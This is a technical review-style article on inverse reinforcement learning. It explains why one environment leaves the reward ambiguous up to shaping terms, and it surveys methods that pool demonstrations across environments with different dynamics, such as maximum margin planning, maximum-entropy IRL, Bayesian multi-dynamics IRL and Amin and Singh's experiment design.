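# Learning one reward function from demonstrations in several environments

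## Why demonstrations from one environment leave the reward ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour demonstrated by a person or a well-trained program. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies this function and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from observed choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the machine-learning version in 2000.

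Imitating a demonstrator does not require learning a reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. Learning the reward is useful because it should still apply when circumstances change, while copied actions often do not. Ng and Russell argued, in a line quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from finance. To forecast the effect of a tax on transactions, an analyst needs to know what investors prefer, because their current trading habits formed without the tax.

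Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another. Pooling demonstrations of the same task from several environments can help, because a reward that fits by accident in one may not fit in another. Whether this works, and how many environments it takes, depends on exactly which rewards fit the demonstrations in each environment.

### Environments, policies and soft-optimal behaviour

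An environment consists of a set of states S, a set of actions, transition dynamics T and a discount factor γ. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) give the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count; at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. The reward function r(s,a) is not part of the environment. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

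An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show the problem. In each state, the agent can "stay" or "switch" to the other state. Each step in A gives a reward of 0 and each step in B gives a reward of 1, whichever action the agent takes. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent that maximised its discounted reward would switch out of A at once and then stay in B for ever. An observer would learn very little from watching it, since it would do the same if the reward in B were 100. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration.

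Most theoretical work on the question therefore assumes a softer demonstrator, one who maximises

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ].

Here H is the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ > 0 sets how much the agent values randomness. The policy that maximises this sum is called the soft-optimal policy. It takes every action some of the time and better actions more often, so we can learn something about how much better an action is from how often the agent takes it. As λ approaches zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches the strict maximiser.

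Three equations describe the soft-optimal agent completely:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/λ )

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ )

V is the soft value function, the expected discounted reward plus entropy bonus from state s onwards. Q is the same quantity with the first action fixed.

Real people do not maximise entropy, but economists derive the same equations without assuming that they do. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the option with the highest value, which includes a private random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models produce identical policies when the scales of shock and entropy match, so they cannot be told apart from a log of states and actions.

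In the two-state world, take λ = 1. Both states offer the same pair of destinations, so V(B) = V(A) + 1. The second equation then becomes V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.9), which gives V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. In state A the agent compares 0.9 × 12.41 for staying with 0.9 × 13.41 for switching. The difference is 0.9, so the agent switches with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.711. In state B it stays with the same probability.

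### The numbers that no demonstration can fix

Now suppose an observer has unlimited demonstrations from one environment, knows T, γ and λ, and so knows π exactly. The observer can take the logarithm of the third equation, substitute the first for Q, and rearrange:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s').

Everything on the right is known except V. If the demonstrations revealed V, the observer could simply read off the reward. They do not, and Cao and colleagues proved that the gap is as wide as it could be. Pick any function v on the states, put it where V stands, and the reward

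r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

explains the observed policy perfectly.

The check takes a few lines. Guess that v is the soft value function for this reward. In the first equation the two sums over next states cancel and leave Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The second equation then asks for λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which is just v(s), because the probabilities add up to one. So the guess is consistent. To rule out a second solution, let g(s) be the difference between the real soft value function and v, divided by λ. It has to satisfy

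exp g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) g(s') ).

The right-hand side is an average, so at the state where g is smallest it is at least exp(γ min g). This gives min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g ≥ 0. The same reasoning at the state where g is largest gives max g ≤ 0. Hence g is zero everywhere, v is the soft value function, and the third equation gives π.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n numbers remain free, one per state. In the two-state world, the reward has four entries and the policy gives two numbers, so the observer can choose any values for v(A) and v(B).

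Choosing v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 13.41 returns the true reward. Setting both to zero gives r' = log π, which gives higher reward to actions the expert took more often: −0.34 for switching in A or staying in B, and −1.24 for the two rarer actions. This reward does not encode B as a better state than A. A third choice, v(A) = 10 and v(B) = 0, gives a reward that looks strange, with 9.66 for switching out of A and −10.24 for switching back. Under all three rewards, the agent leaves A with probability 0.711 and stays in B with the same probability.

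One of the n degrees of freedom in v is harmless, which leaves n − 1 that matter. Adding a constant c to v in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every entry of the reward, which doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Behaviour alone can therefore identify the reward at best up to a constant, and only if λ is known, since doubling both the reward and λ leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

More demonstrations from the same environment cannot supply them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how strongly the expert's behaviour responds when the reward moves a little in a given direction. Along the free directions the response is exactly zero, so no number of trajectories yields an estimate. They add that the reward is also ambiguous in states the agent cannot reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement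 Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to general state and action spaces, again with an allowance for whatever the expert has no chance of visiting. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that one environment may still fail to single out the true reward even when a teacher can give unlimited feedback in several forms. It also shows that environments can differ in how much they reveal. In its example, teaching in one of two environments recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failure in the first.

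An analyst can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one particular action is known in every state. These n known rewards make up for the n missing numbers, so the formula determines v. Economists call this action an anchor action, and Kang associates the approach with Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work. Any errors in the assumed rewards carry over to the recovered reward function.

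### Shaping terms and what they carry with them

Subtract one reward that fits the expert from another and what remains is always of the form

w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s'),

where w is the difference between the two choices of v. This is a shaping term. The name comes from research on how to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an engineer can safely add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s', for any function Φ on the states. The reason is bookkeeping. Each state's Φ enters the discounted sum once on arrival and leaves it again on the next step, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state. The agent cannot influence where it started, so its preferences among policies stay the same.

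A shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state s′, so it cancels along a trajectory under any dynamics. The reward that IRL recovers usually depends only on the state and action, so its shaping term uses the average of Φ over next states, computed with the dynamics T of the environment where the demonstrations took place. In an environment where the same action leads elsewhere, the terms no longer cancel. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show this for deterministic dynamics in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adding γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as action a leads from s to T(s,a), but the bonus is no longer a shaping term if a leads somewhere else.

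Letting the learned reward depend on the landing state as well makes the ambiguity worse. Within one environment, the agent's behaviour depends only on the average of r(s,a,s') over landing states, so a learner can shift reward from one landing state to another without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards of this form and find structure in the ambiguity that does not appear when rewards depend only on state and action.

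Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in the two-state world, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it where it is. The true reward does not depend on the action labels, so an agent that replans with it chooses "stay" in A with probability 0.711 and moves to B as often as before.

An agent that plans afresh with r' = log π repeats the expert's button presses. Its soft value function is zero in both states whatever the dynamics, because the second equation reduces to the logarithm of the sum of the expert's action probabilities, which is log 1. Its policy therefore depends only on the immediate reward r' and matches the expert's. In A it presses "switch" with probability 0.711, which leaves it in A, so it reaches B with probability only 0.289. In the long run it spends 29 per cent of its time in B, whereas an agent planning with the true reward would spend 71 per cent.

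The third reward leads to very bad behaviour. The agent gets 9.66 each time it presses "switch" in A, and because that button no longer takes it out of A, the agent keeps pressing it forever.

| Choice of v(A), v(B) | r(A, stay) | r(A, switch) | r(B, stay) | r(B, switch) | A to B, original | A to B, wires crossed | Regret from A, wires crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.41, 13.41 (true reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0 |
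| 0, 0 (r' = log π) | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 3.80 |
| 10, 0 | −0.24 | 9.66 | −0.34 | −10.24 | 0.711 | below 0.001 | 12.41 |

Regret is the true reward an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. The table includes the entropy bonus in the true reward. The soft-optimal agent in A can expect a total of 12.41. With r', the agent loses 3.80 of this. Its choices are exactly as random as the expert's, so it earns the same entropy bonus, and the whole loss comes from missed visits to B. With the third reward, it loses nearly all of the 12.41.

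Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same situation geometrically. In the space of all rewards, the shaping terms of one environment form a subspace with as many dimensions as there are states. Demonstrations from that environment show only that the true reward lies somewhere on a particular shifted copy of this subspace. Changing the dynamics tilts the subspace, but it always contains the constant rewards. A false reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant may therefore lie on the shifted copy for one set of dynamics and off it for another.

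### Testing a reward under unseen dynamics

All three rows of the table fit the demonstrations perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that a reward will transfer. The standard test of transfer is to learn a reward from demonstrations, freeze it, and use it to train a new policy in a changed environment with ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers then score that policy by the true reward, which they know because they built the expert themselves. "Unseen dynamics" means transition dynamics under which the learner had no demonstrations. Researchers compare the score with that of a policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment, which shows what was achievable, and with that of a copied policy carried over unchanged, which shows how well the learner would have done without any reward.

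Fu and colleagues ran this test on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When their basic algorithm learns a reward over states and actions, it converges on log π, the r' of the two-state example. They call such a reward "entangled". Under a new transition matrix, a policy trained on the learned reward did only slightly better than acting at random. In a second experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall, which it could pass on the left during training but only on the right in the test. Rewards over states and actions led the new policy to take the old route, which was now blocked. Their remedy was to let the reward depend on the state alone. The experts in these experiments were simulated and designed to be soft-optimal or nearly so. With a human demonstrator, the assumed link between reward and behaviour is also wrong to some degree, a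 problem to which Skalse and Abate devote much of their analysis.

A definition of transfer must specify how much regret to tolerate and over which environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the policy trained on it loses at most ε under every member of the set. Villin and colleagues also consider the worst case over the available environments. If the set contains only the training environment, every reward in the table is transferable with ε = 0, so the ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants imitation in that environment. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitation, where a wrong reward can be acceptable, from learning what a person wants, where it can't.

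### Which pooled demonstrations help

Researchers pool demonstrations for several reasons, and not every pool touches this ambiguity.

Some collections contain demonstrations of different goals in the same environment, with the same physics, such as one person making tea in a kitchen and another washing up there. This is the setting of multi-task IRL, which includes *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and earlier work on "multiple intentions". Pooling the demonstrations can help sort them by goal or learn a new goal from fewer examples. But T is the same throughout, and each goal has its own reward and its own unknown v, so ten goals leave ten sets of n free numbers unless the analyst assumes that the rewards share some structure.

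Other collections record different styles of doing one task. For example, two drivers both want to get home, but one drives more erratically. The simplest model gives them the same reward and different values of λ. Subtracting one driver's formula from the other's cancels the shared reward. Because T and γ are the same for both drivers, the remaining equation determines only the difference between their value functions. Any v for the first driver still has a matching v for the second, so the shared reward is as ambiguous as it was with one driver. If style is instead modeled as a personal term added to each driver's reward, the learner has even more unknowns.

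Pooling demonstrations helps when the environments share a reward but have different dynamics. The same r must then satisfy the formula with T₁ and some v₁, and with T₂ and some v₂, so a false reward fits both sets of demonstrations only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term in each environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can shape it into the same false reward. In the two-state world, crossing the wires rules out r', because the expert would then leave A with probability 0.711, while r' predicts 0.289. Changing the discount factor can have the same effect as changing the dynamics, since γ multiplies T in the formula. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition that determines whether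 a given pair of environments is enough.

Villin and colleagues mention two practical sources of such data, a robotics laboratory that varies the mass or friction of the objects its robot handles and a driving simulator that varies the condition of the road. Both changes are cheap. The main expense is the skilled operator the laboratory needs for every demonstration.

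## 2006–2020: fitting one set of reward weights across many known environments

Engineers pooled demonstrations from several environments well before anyone had worked out which environments remove the ambiguity. The early methods share a simple recipe. The learner knows the transition dynamics of every environment m and describes each state and action by a short list of numbers, called features, such as whether a patch of ground is road or grass and how steep it is. The reward is a weighted sum of these features,

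r_m(s,a) = w · f_m(s,a),

and the weights w are the same in every environment. For each environment the learner works out how badly a candidate w explains the demonstrations. It then adds up these errors and adjusts w to reduce the total.

Features greatly reduce the number of unknowns, because ten features need only ten weights, however large the maps are. The weights also apply wherever someone can measure the features, whereas a table of rewards made for one map is useless on another map with different places.

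### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed the idea for outdoor robots. The robot's perception software turns sensor readings into features on a map, and a planner then looks for the path with the lowest cost, or negative reward. Engineers usually set the costs by hand, watched the robot, and adjusted them. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn the costs from paths that an expert draws on a map.

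Each training map i is a planning problem of its own, with its own dynamics, features, start and goal. A path μ lists how often the robot visits each state-action pair. The matrix F_i holds the features of every pair, so F_i μ is the path's total feature count and w·F_i μ is its total reward. With μ_i as the expert's path, the method minimises

c(w) = (1/n) Σ_i β_i [ max over μ in G_i of ( w·F_i μ + l_i·μ ) − w·F_i μ_i ] + (ρ/2)‖w‖².

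G_i is the set of visit counts that the dynamics of map i allow. The vector l_i sets a penalty for straying from the expert's path. In the simplest version, the penalty is the number of cells that the robot visits and the expert did not. The factors β_i correct for differences in path length, and the last term keeps the weights small. Ratliff and colleagues squared the bracketed term in their experiments.

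The bracket is zero only if the expert's path scores better than every other path by at least that path's penalty. Setting all the weights to zero gives every path the same score, so the expert's path has no margin and the error on each map is positive.

To train the weights, the program adds the penalties to the current reward on each map and finds the best path μ*_i with an ordinary planner. With the bracket unsquared, it then takes a step of size α:

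w ← w − α [ (1/n) Σ_i β_i F_i (μ*_i − μ_i) + ρw ].

Features that the planner's path collects more often than the expert's lose weight, and features that the expert collects more often gain it.

Pooling demonstrations from several maps can narrow the range of possible reward weights, as in this made-up example with road and grass. On the first map, the robot can reach its goal over 10 cells of road or 4 cells of grass, and the expert takes the road. The penalty for a cell of grass must therefore be more than 2.5 times the penalty for a cell of road. On the second map, the choice is between 10 cells of road and 2 of grass, and the expert crosses the grass, so the ratio must be below 5. The ratio is therefore between 2.5 and 5, a range that neither map could establish alone.

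The method still has to pick one value in that range. The smallest weights that give the full margin on both maps are a cost of 7 for grass and 2.4 for road, a ratio of about 2.9. This ratio comes from the margin rule and the preference for small weights. The demonstrations are no stronger evidence for 2.9 than for 4.5, because an expert whose true ratio was 4.5 would have drawn the same two paths.

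This did not matter to Ratliff and colleagues, who wanted to reproduce behaviour and explicitly took no position on whether the expert had a real reward function. In their first experiment, they gave the program one example path on a satellite image, with features built from five colour classes. The planner followed roads in a separate region after training on a path along the road, and stayed among trees after training on a path hidden among trees. In a second experiment, with laser readings from a helicopter, the learned planner avoided buildings and grass in a held-out area.

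They compared this with a classifier that copied the expert's next step directly. It typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of steps correctly, but its paths were poor, presumably because small errors add up along a route. Costs fitted to regions a trainer had labelled by hand also led to worse planning, even though the trainer had already seen the cost maps learned by the new method. The evidence for transfer is mostly pictures of paths, and the test regions came from the same kind of imagery as the training regions.

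They also proved a bound for a learner that receives maps one at a time and is shown the correct path after each attempt. If the features have norm at most 1 and some weights w* give the full margin on every map, the total planning loss over n maps is at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The average loss per map is then at most 0.24‖w*‖ after 100 maps and 0.03‖w*‖ after 10,000. The bound limits the loss only on the maps the learner receives. It doesn't guarantee that w approaches the expert's weights, because it holds even if all the maps are identical and the later ones add no information about the reward.

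### The pooled maximum-entropy gradient

Maximum margin planning works poorly when no single set of weights makes the expert's path the best one on every map, which happens whenever the expert makes mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore assigns every path a probability proportional to exp(w·f), where w is the reward weights and f is the path's total feature counts. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

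The weights that best explain the data maximise the log-probability of all the demonstrated paths. Log-probabilities from separate environments add up, and so do their gradients. With equally many demonstrations in each environment, the pooled gradient is proportional to

Σ_m ( f̃_m − Σ_s D_m(s) f_m(s) ).

Here f̃_m is the average feature count of the demonstrations in environment m, and D_m(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the current weights. To find D_m, the program works backwards from the end of the path to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the visits. The dynamics of each environment enter only through D_m. The method can use any number of environments, but it must solve each one again after every change to the weights.

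At the best-fitting weights the sum is zero, so the feature counts match in total, but one environment may still show too much grass and another too little. If all the demonstrators share a reward that the features can express, and there are many demonstrations, the true weights make each bracket zero. A mismatch that persists in individual environments therefore suggests that the features leave something out or that the demonstrators want different things.

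A demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse route also gives more information. Suppose the true penalties are g = 0.4 per grass cell and r = 0.1 per road cell. On the first map above, the total penalty is 1.0 for the road and 1.6 for the grass, so the demonstrator takes the road 65 per cent of the time. On the second, the penalty for the grass is 0.8, and the demonstrator crosses it 55 per cent of the time. These frequencies give two equations, 4g − 10r = 0.6 and 10r − 2g = 0.2, whose only solution is g = 0.4 and r = 0.1. The strict expert's choices on the same maps gave only a range for the ratio of g to r.

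The formula for path probabilities is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The soft-optimal policy doesn't need this assumption. This matters when the environments differ in their transition probabilities.

Their own data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as an environment whose states were over 300,000 road segments. Each destination defined a slightly different planning problem, but they assumed that the weights were the same for every destination, so all the trips could train one set of weights on 22 features such as road type and left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver covered, compared with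 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route. The held-out trips used the same city's roads, so the test shows that the weights carry over to new destinations, which is a mild change of environment.

### Demonstrations under different winds

In the robot and taxi studies, the maps varied naturally. Yusuke Nakata and Sachiyo Arai at Chiba University instead deliberately varied the transition dynamics over a fixed set of states and pooled the demonstrations to get a better reward. Their first version, *状態遷移確率の異なるMDP環境間で無矛盾な報酬の推定法* (Nakata and Arai, 2019), extends the linear program that Ng and Russell had used for one environment. Given the expert's complete policy in each environment, it accepts only rewards under which the expert's action is at least as good as any other in every state of every environment. This condition is necessary for a reward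 to be the true one, but not sufficient, since constant rewards always satisfy it.

In the thesis *複数のマルコフ決定過程における逆強化学習に関する研究*, which collects this work, Nakata (2021) tested the program on a grid of 25 cells. The true reward was 10 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. In windy cells, the agent was blown downwind with probability 30 per cent, whatever action it chose. The wind blew left in one environment and upward in the other. Nakata then measured the regret of each learned reward over 500 environments with random winds.

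| Demonstrations used | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Wind left only | 0.00697 | 0.00855 |
| Wind up only | 0.00651 | 0.00823 |
| Both, learned separately and averaged | 0.00059 | 0.00081 |
| Both, learned jointly | 0.00039 | 0.00080 |

Adding a second environment cut regret more than tenfold, and just averaging the two rewards achieved most of that reduction. The joint program lowered regret by a further third, but this difference is small compared with the variation across test environments. Its clearer advantage is that its reward made the expert's policy optimal in both training environments, while the averaged reward did not.

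All of these regrets are small compared with the reward of about 14 that an agent collects by staying at the goal. The discount factor of 0.3 makes the test easy, because it reduces a reward five steps away to less than 1/400 of its original value. The reward learned jointly from two environments produces good behaviour under new winds, but it is far from the true reward. It rises in steps towards the corner and is 9.8 in the neighbouring cells, where the true reward is 0.

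The linear program needs the expert's whole policy, and a single mistake by the expert can rule out the true reward. Nakata and Arai (2019), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Demonstrations of an Expert in Multiple Dynamics*, turned to a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution P(R) over rewards and updates it on recorded trajectories. With demonstrations D_m from environment E_m, the posterior is

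P(R | all D_m, E_m) = (1/Z′) exp( κ Σ_m Σ_{(s,a) in D_m} Q*(s,a,R,E_m) ) P(R).

Q* is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and κ sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. A reward gains support from every environment in which the expert's actions have high value under that reward.

To turn exp(κQ*) into the probability of an action, the printed formula should divide it by its sum over all the actions in that state. Without this division, a reward set to its maximum everywhere would score best, because it makes every action as valuable as possible.

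Nobody can compute this distribution directly, so the program draws samples from it with a random walk over rewards. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward R, checks whether the old policies are still optimal, and plans again if they are not. With M environments, one step can mean planning M times. Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, reduced this by drawing N of the M environments at random for each step. The program moves to the new reward R′ if

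(1/M) log( u P(R)/P(R′) ) < (1/N) Σ_n [ log P(D_n,E_n|R′) − log P(D_n,E_n|R) ],

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over the N chosen environments. With N = M this is the standard acceptance rule. With a smaller N, the average over a few environments stands in for the average over all of them, and the samples become approximate.

The researchers tested the program on a grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. Each cell had a wind blowing up, down, left, right or not at all, and the agent moved with the wind 30 per cent of the time. The expert gave demonstrations in 8 environments, and the program used 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them at each step. The researchers measured regret in 100 environments with newly drawn winds and ran each experiment 10 times. The number of environments used per step made no significant difference. But the winds in these environments were all drawn from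 the same distribution, so one environment was a fair substitute for another. If two rewards could be distinguished in only one of the eight environments, a program using one environment per step would use that environment in only one step out of eight.

With the batch size fixed at 1, they also varied the number of environments with demonstrations. The 2020 paper states that regret "decreases as the number of environments for reward estimation decreases". This is almost certainly a slip, because the paper's introduction recommends collecting demonstrations in several environments, and Nakata writes in the thesis that the estimated reward improves as environments are added.

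The thesis also proves that, when the program uses all M environments at each step, the number of steps needed for accurate samples does not grow with M. The proof assumes that the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to the total number of demonstrated actions. Nakata argues that this is harmless because rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But with κ fixed, smaller rewards imply a more random expert. The exponent in the posterior then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many demonstrations there are, so the data can shift the prior only by a bounded factor. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case where many demonstrations narrow the posterior to a few rewards.

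### When the demonstrators want different things

All these methods assume that the demonstrators share one reward. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) had already relaxed this assumption. In its model, each demonstration has its own reward, drawn from one unknown distribution that the program also learns. The demonstrations may come from one person doing several tasks or from several people with different preferences. If most of the inferred rewards are high in the same states, the program predicts that the next one will be too, which helps when each demonstration is short.

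They tested the multitask model on randomly generated problems with 20 tasks and demonstrations of 50 steps each. It beat a simpler model that fit a single reward to all the demonstrations, and its advantage grew with more demonstrations. The simpler model slowly got worse because it averaged preferences that differed.

Allowing rewards to differ between environments makes the ambiguity harder to remove. Each environment can keep a false reward that fits its demonstrations, and only the assumed similarity between tasks limits how far the rewards can differ. An analyst pooling data from several drivers has to decide whether the drivers want different things or only drive on different roads. The demonstrations may not settle this, since a slightly different reward for each driver can often explain the same data.

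### Which environments, and which new maps

None of the pooling methods tests whether the chosen environments determine the shared reward. They return an answer regardless, because a margin, a prior or a penalty on large weights picks one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. In the road and grass example, a second map offering 20 cells of road or 8 of grass would add nothing, since the ratio is again 2.5. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, it would give the first equation multiplied by two. A hundred maps with that ratio would determine the weights no better than one. *Transferable Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations in Multiple Dynamics* (Nakaguchi, 2020) addressed the problem directly, using demonstrations under several dynamics to determine the part of the reward that depends on the dynamics. Later Bayesian methods use a posterior over rewards to choose where to ask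 for the next demonstration.

A learned reward can work on a new map even if the demonstrations don't determine it uniquely. Suppose we know from the two training maps only that the penalty for a cell of grass is between 2.5 and 5 times the penalty for a cell of road. If a new map offers a choice between 6 cells of road and 3 of grass, road is better for every ratio in that range. If the choice is between 12 cells of road and 3 of grass, road is better only when the ratio is above 4, which we can't determine from the training maps. Rolland and colleagues later gave a version of the rank condition for rewards built from features.

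Features also fail in ways that more maps of the same kind cannot fix. If no demonstrated or planned path touches water, either because the training maps contain none or because every path avoids it, the feature count for water is always zero and its weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the planner will put no penalty on crossing water. Ratliff and colleagues let the engineer add knowledge about terrain by hand, for example by requiring that one kind of ground be penalized at least twice as heavily as another.

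## 2016–2017: the first proofs that changing the environment reveals the reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments, whereas the pooling methods take them as given. For example, a psychologist who wants to know what a mouse values can rebuild the maze and watch the mouse again. Rolland and colleagues credit this paper and its 2017 successor as the first to investigate when IRL can identify the true reward.

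In both papers, the demonstrator strictly maximises discounted reward, with no entropy bonus. The reward r(s) depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so the proofs don't cover rewards that also depend on the action.

### Ambiguity that no experiment removes

Amin and Singh start from a condition that Ng and Russell proved in 2000. A policy π is optimal for r exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

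(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

T_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and T_π is the transition matrix under the demonstrator's policy π. The vector (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state to an agent that follows π. The condition means that no other action leads to next states with a higher average value. The inequalities are linear in r, so the rewards that satisfy them form a convex region with flat sides. A second environment adds more inequalities, which can shrink the region but not enlarge it.

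Multiplying r by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves all the inequalities true whatever the dynamics, so no experiment can distinguish the new reward from the original. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and treat it as a choice of units. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh therefore rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1 and try to recover only the rescaled version. They exempt agents with a constant reward from this goal, since such agents may behave exactly like agents with real preferences.

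The remaining ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, comes from having seen too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. The observer can test this by moving the walls. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 settles at y, 4 steps away, when x is 11 steps away and all other squares give nothing. Then y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷ of x's, or about 21 per cent. If the agent goes to x once a new layout brings x closer, the observer also has an upper limit on y's reward relative to x's.

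### An experimenter who can set every transition

Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities over a fixed set of d states. To find the best state, the experimenter runs a tournament, pairing up the states and giving the agent two actions in each, to stay or to move to the partner. Every pair is a copy of the two-state world, and an agent that leaves A and then stays in B shows that B is at least as good as A. One experiment tests all the pairs and eliminates half the candidates, so the experimenter finds the best state in about log₂ d experiments. The experimenter then runs a second tournament to find the worst state.

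The experimenter then uses lotteries to place every other state between the best and worst states. The environment is changed so that the agent can never leave either of those two. In each remaining state, one action keeps the agent where it is, and the other is a lottery that sends it to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. On the rescaled reward, the lottery is worth p per step, so the agent takes the lottery when p exceeds its current state's reward.

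Suppose state C has a rescaled reward of 0.3. The experimenter tries p = 0.5 and the agent takes the lottery, so C is worth at most 0.5. At p = 0.25 the agent stays, so C is worth at least 0.25. At p = 0.375 it takes the lottery again, so C is worth between 0.25 and 0.375. Each experiment halves this interval, and p can differ from state to state, so the same experiments can narrow the intervals for all states at once.

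With 1,000 states, the two tournaments take 10 experiments each and seven halvings locate every reward to within 0.01, for a total of 27 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy.

The total is small because the experimenter sees the agent's choice in every state. A recorded path would show much less. In the lottery environments, each path would contain only one informative choice, after which the agent either falls into a trap or stays put, so covering 998 states in each of seven rounds would take nearly 7,000 paths.

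The search also works only if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses the first lottery in C, the experimenter concludes that C is worth at least 0.5. Every later answer then pushes the estimate down towards 0.5, and it can never reach 0.3. A demonstrator who errs 5 per cent of the time would give about 350 wrong answers among the 7,000. The binary search doesn't use the frequency of these errors, whereas a method built for soft-optimal demonstrators would.

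Errors in the assumed dynamics cause errors in the estimated reward. If the agent is indifferent at a lottery that the experimenter believes has p = 0.30, but the real probability is 0.35, the estimate is off by 0.05. The demonstrator also has to know the probabilities. A mouse in a rebuilt maze needs time to learn the new layout, and its early mistakes would look like preferences.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

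Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can change the environment arbitrarily. For example, someone who can only add walls to a maze cannot create a lottery between opposite corners. They therefore also study an experimenter who has a fixed set of environments to choose from and can run a limited number of experiments.

Their algorithm is greedy. For each available environment, it computes the smallest volume of rewards that an observation could rule out, over every reward still possible and every optimal policy the agent might show. It picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest, observes the agent's policy there, removes the rewards that don't fit it, and repeats.

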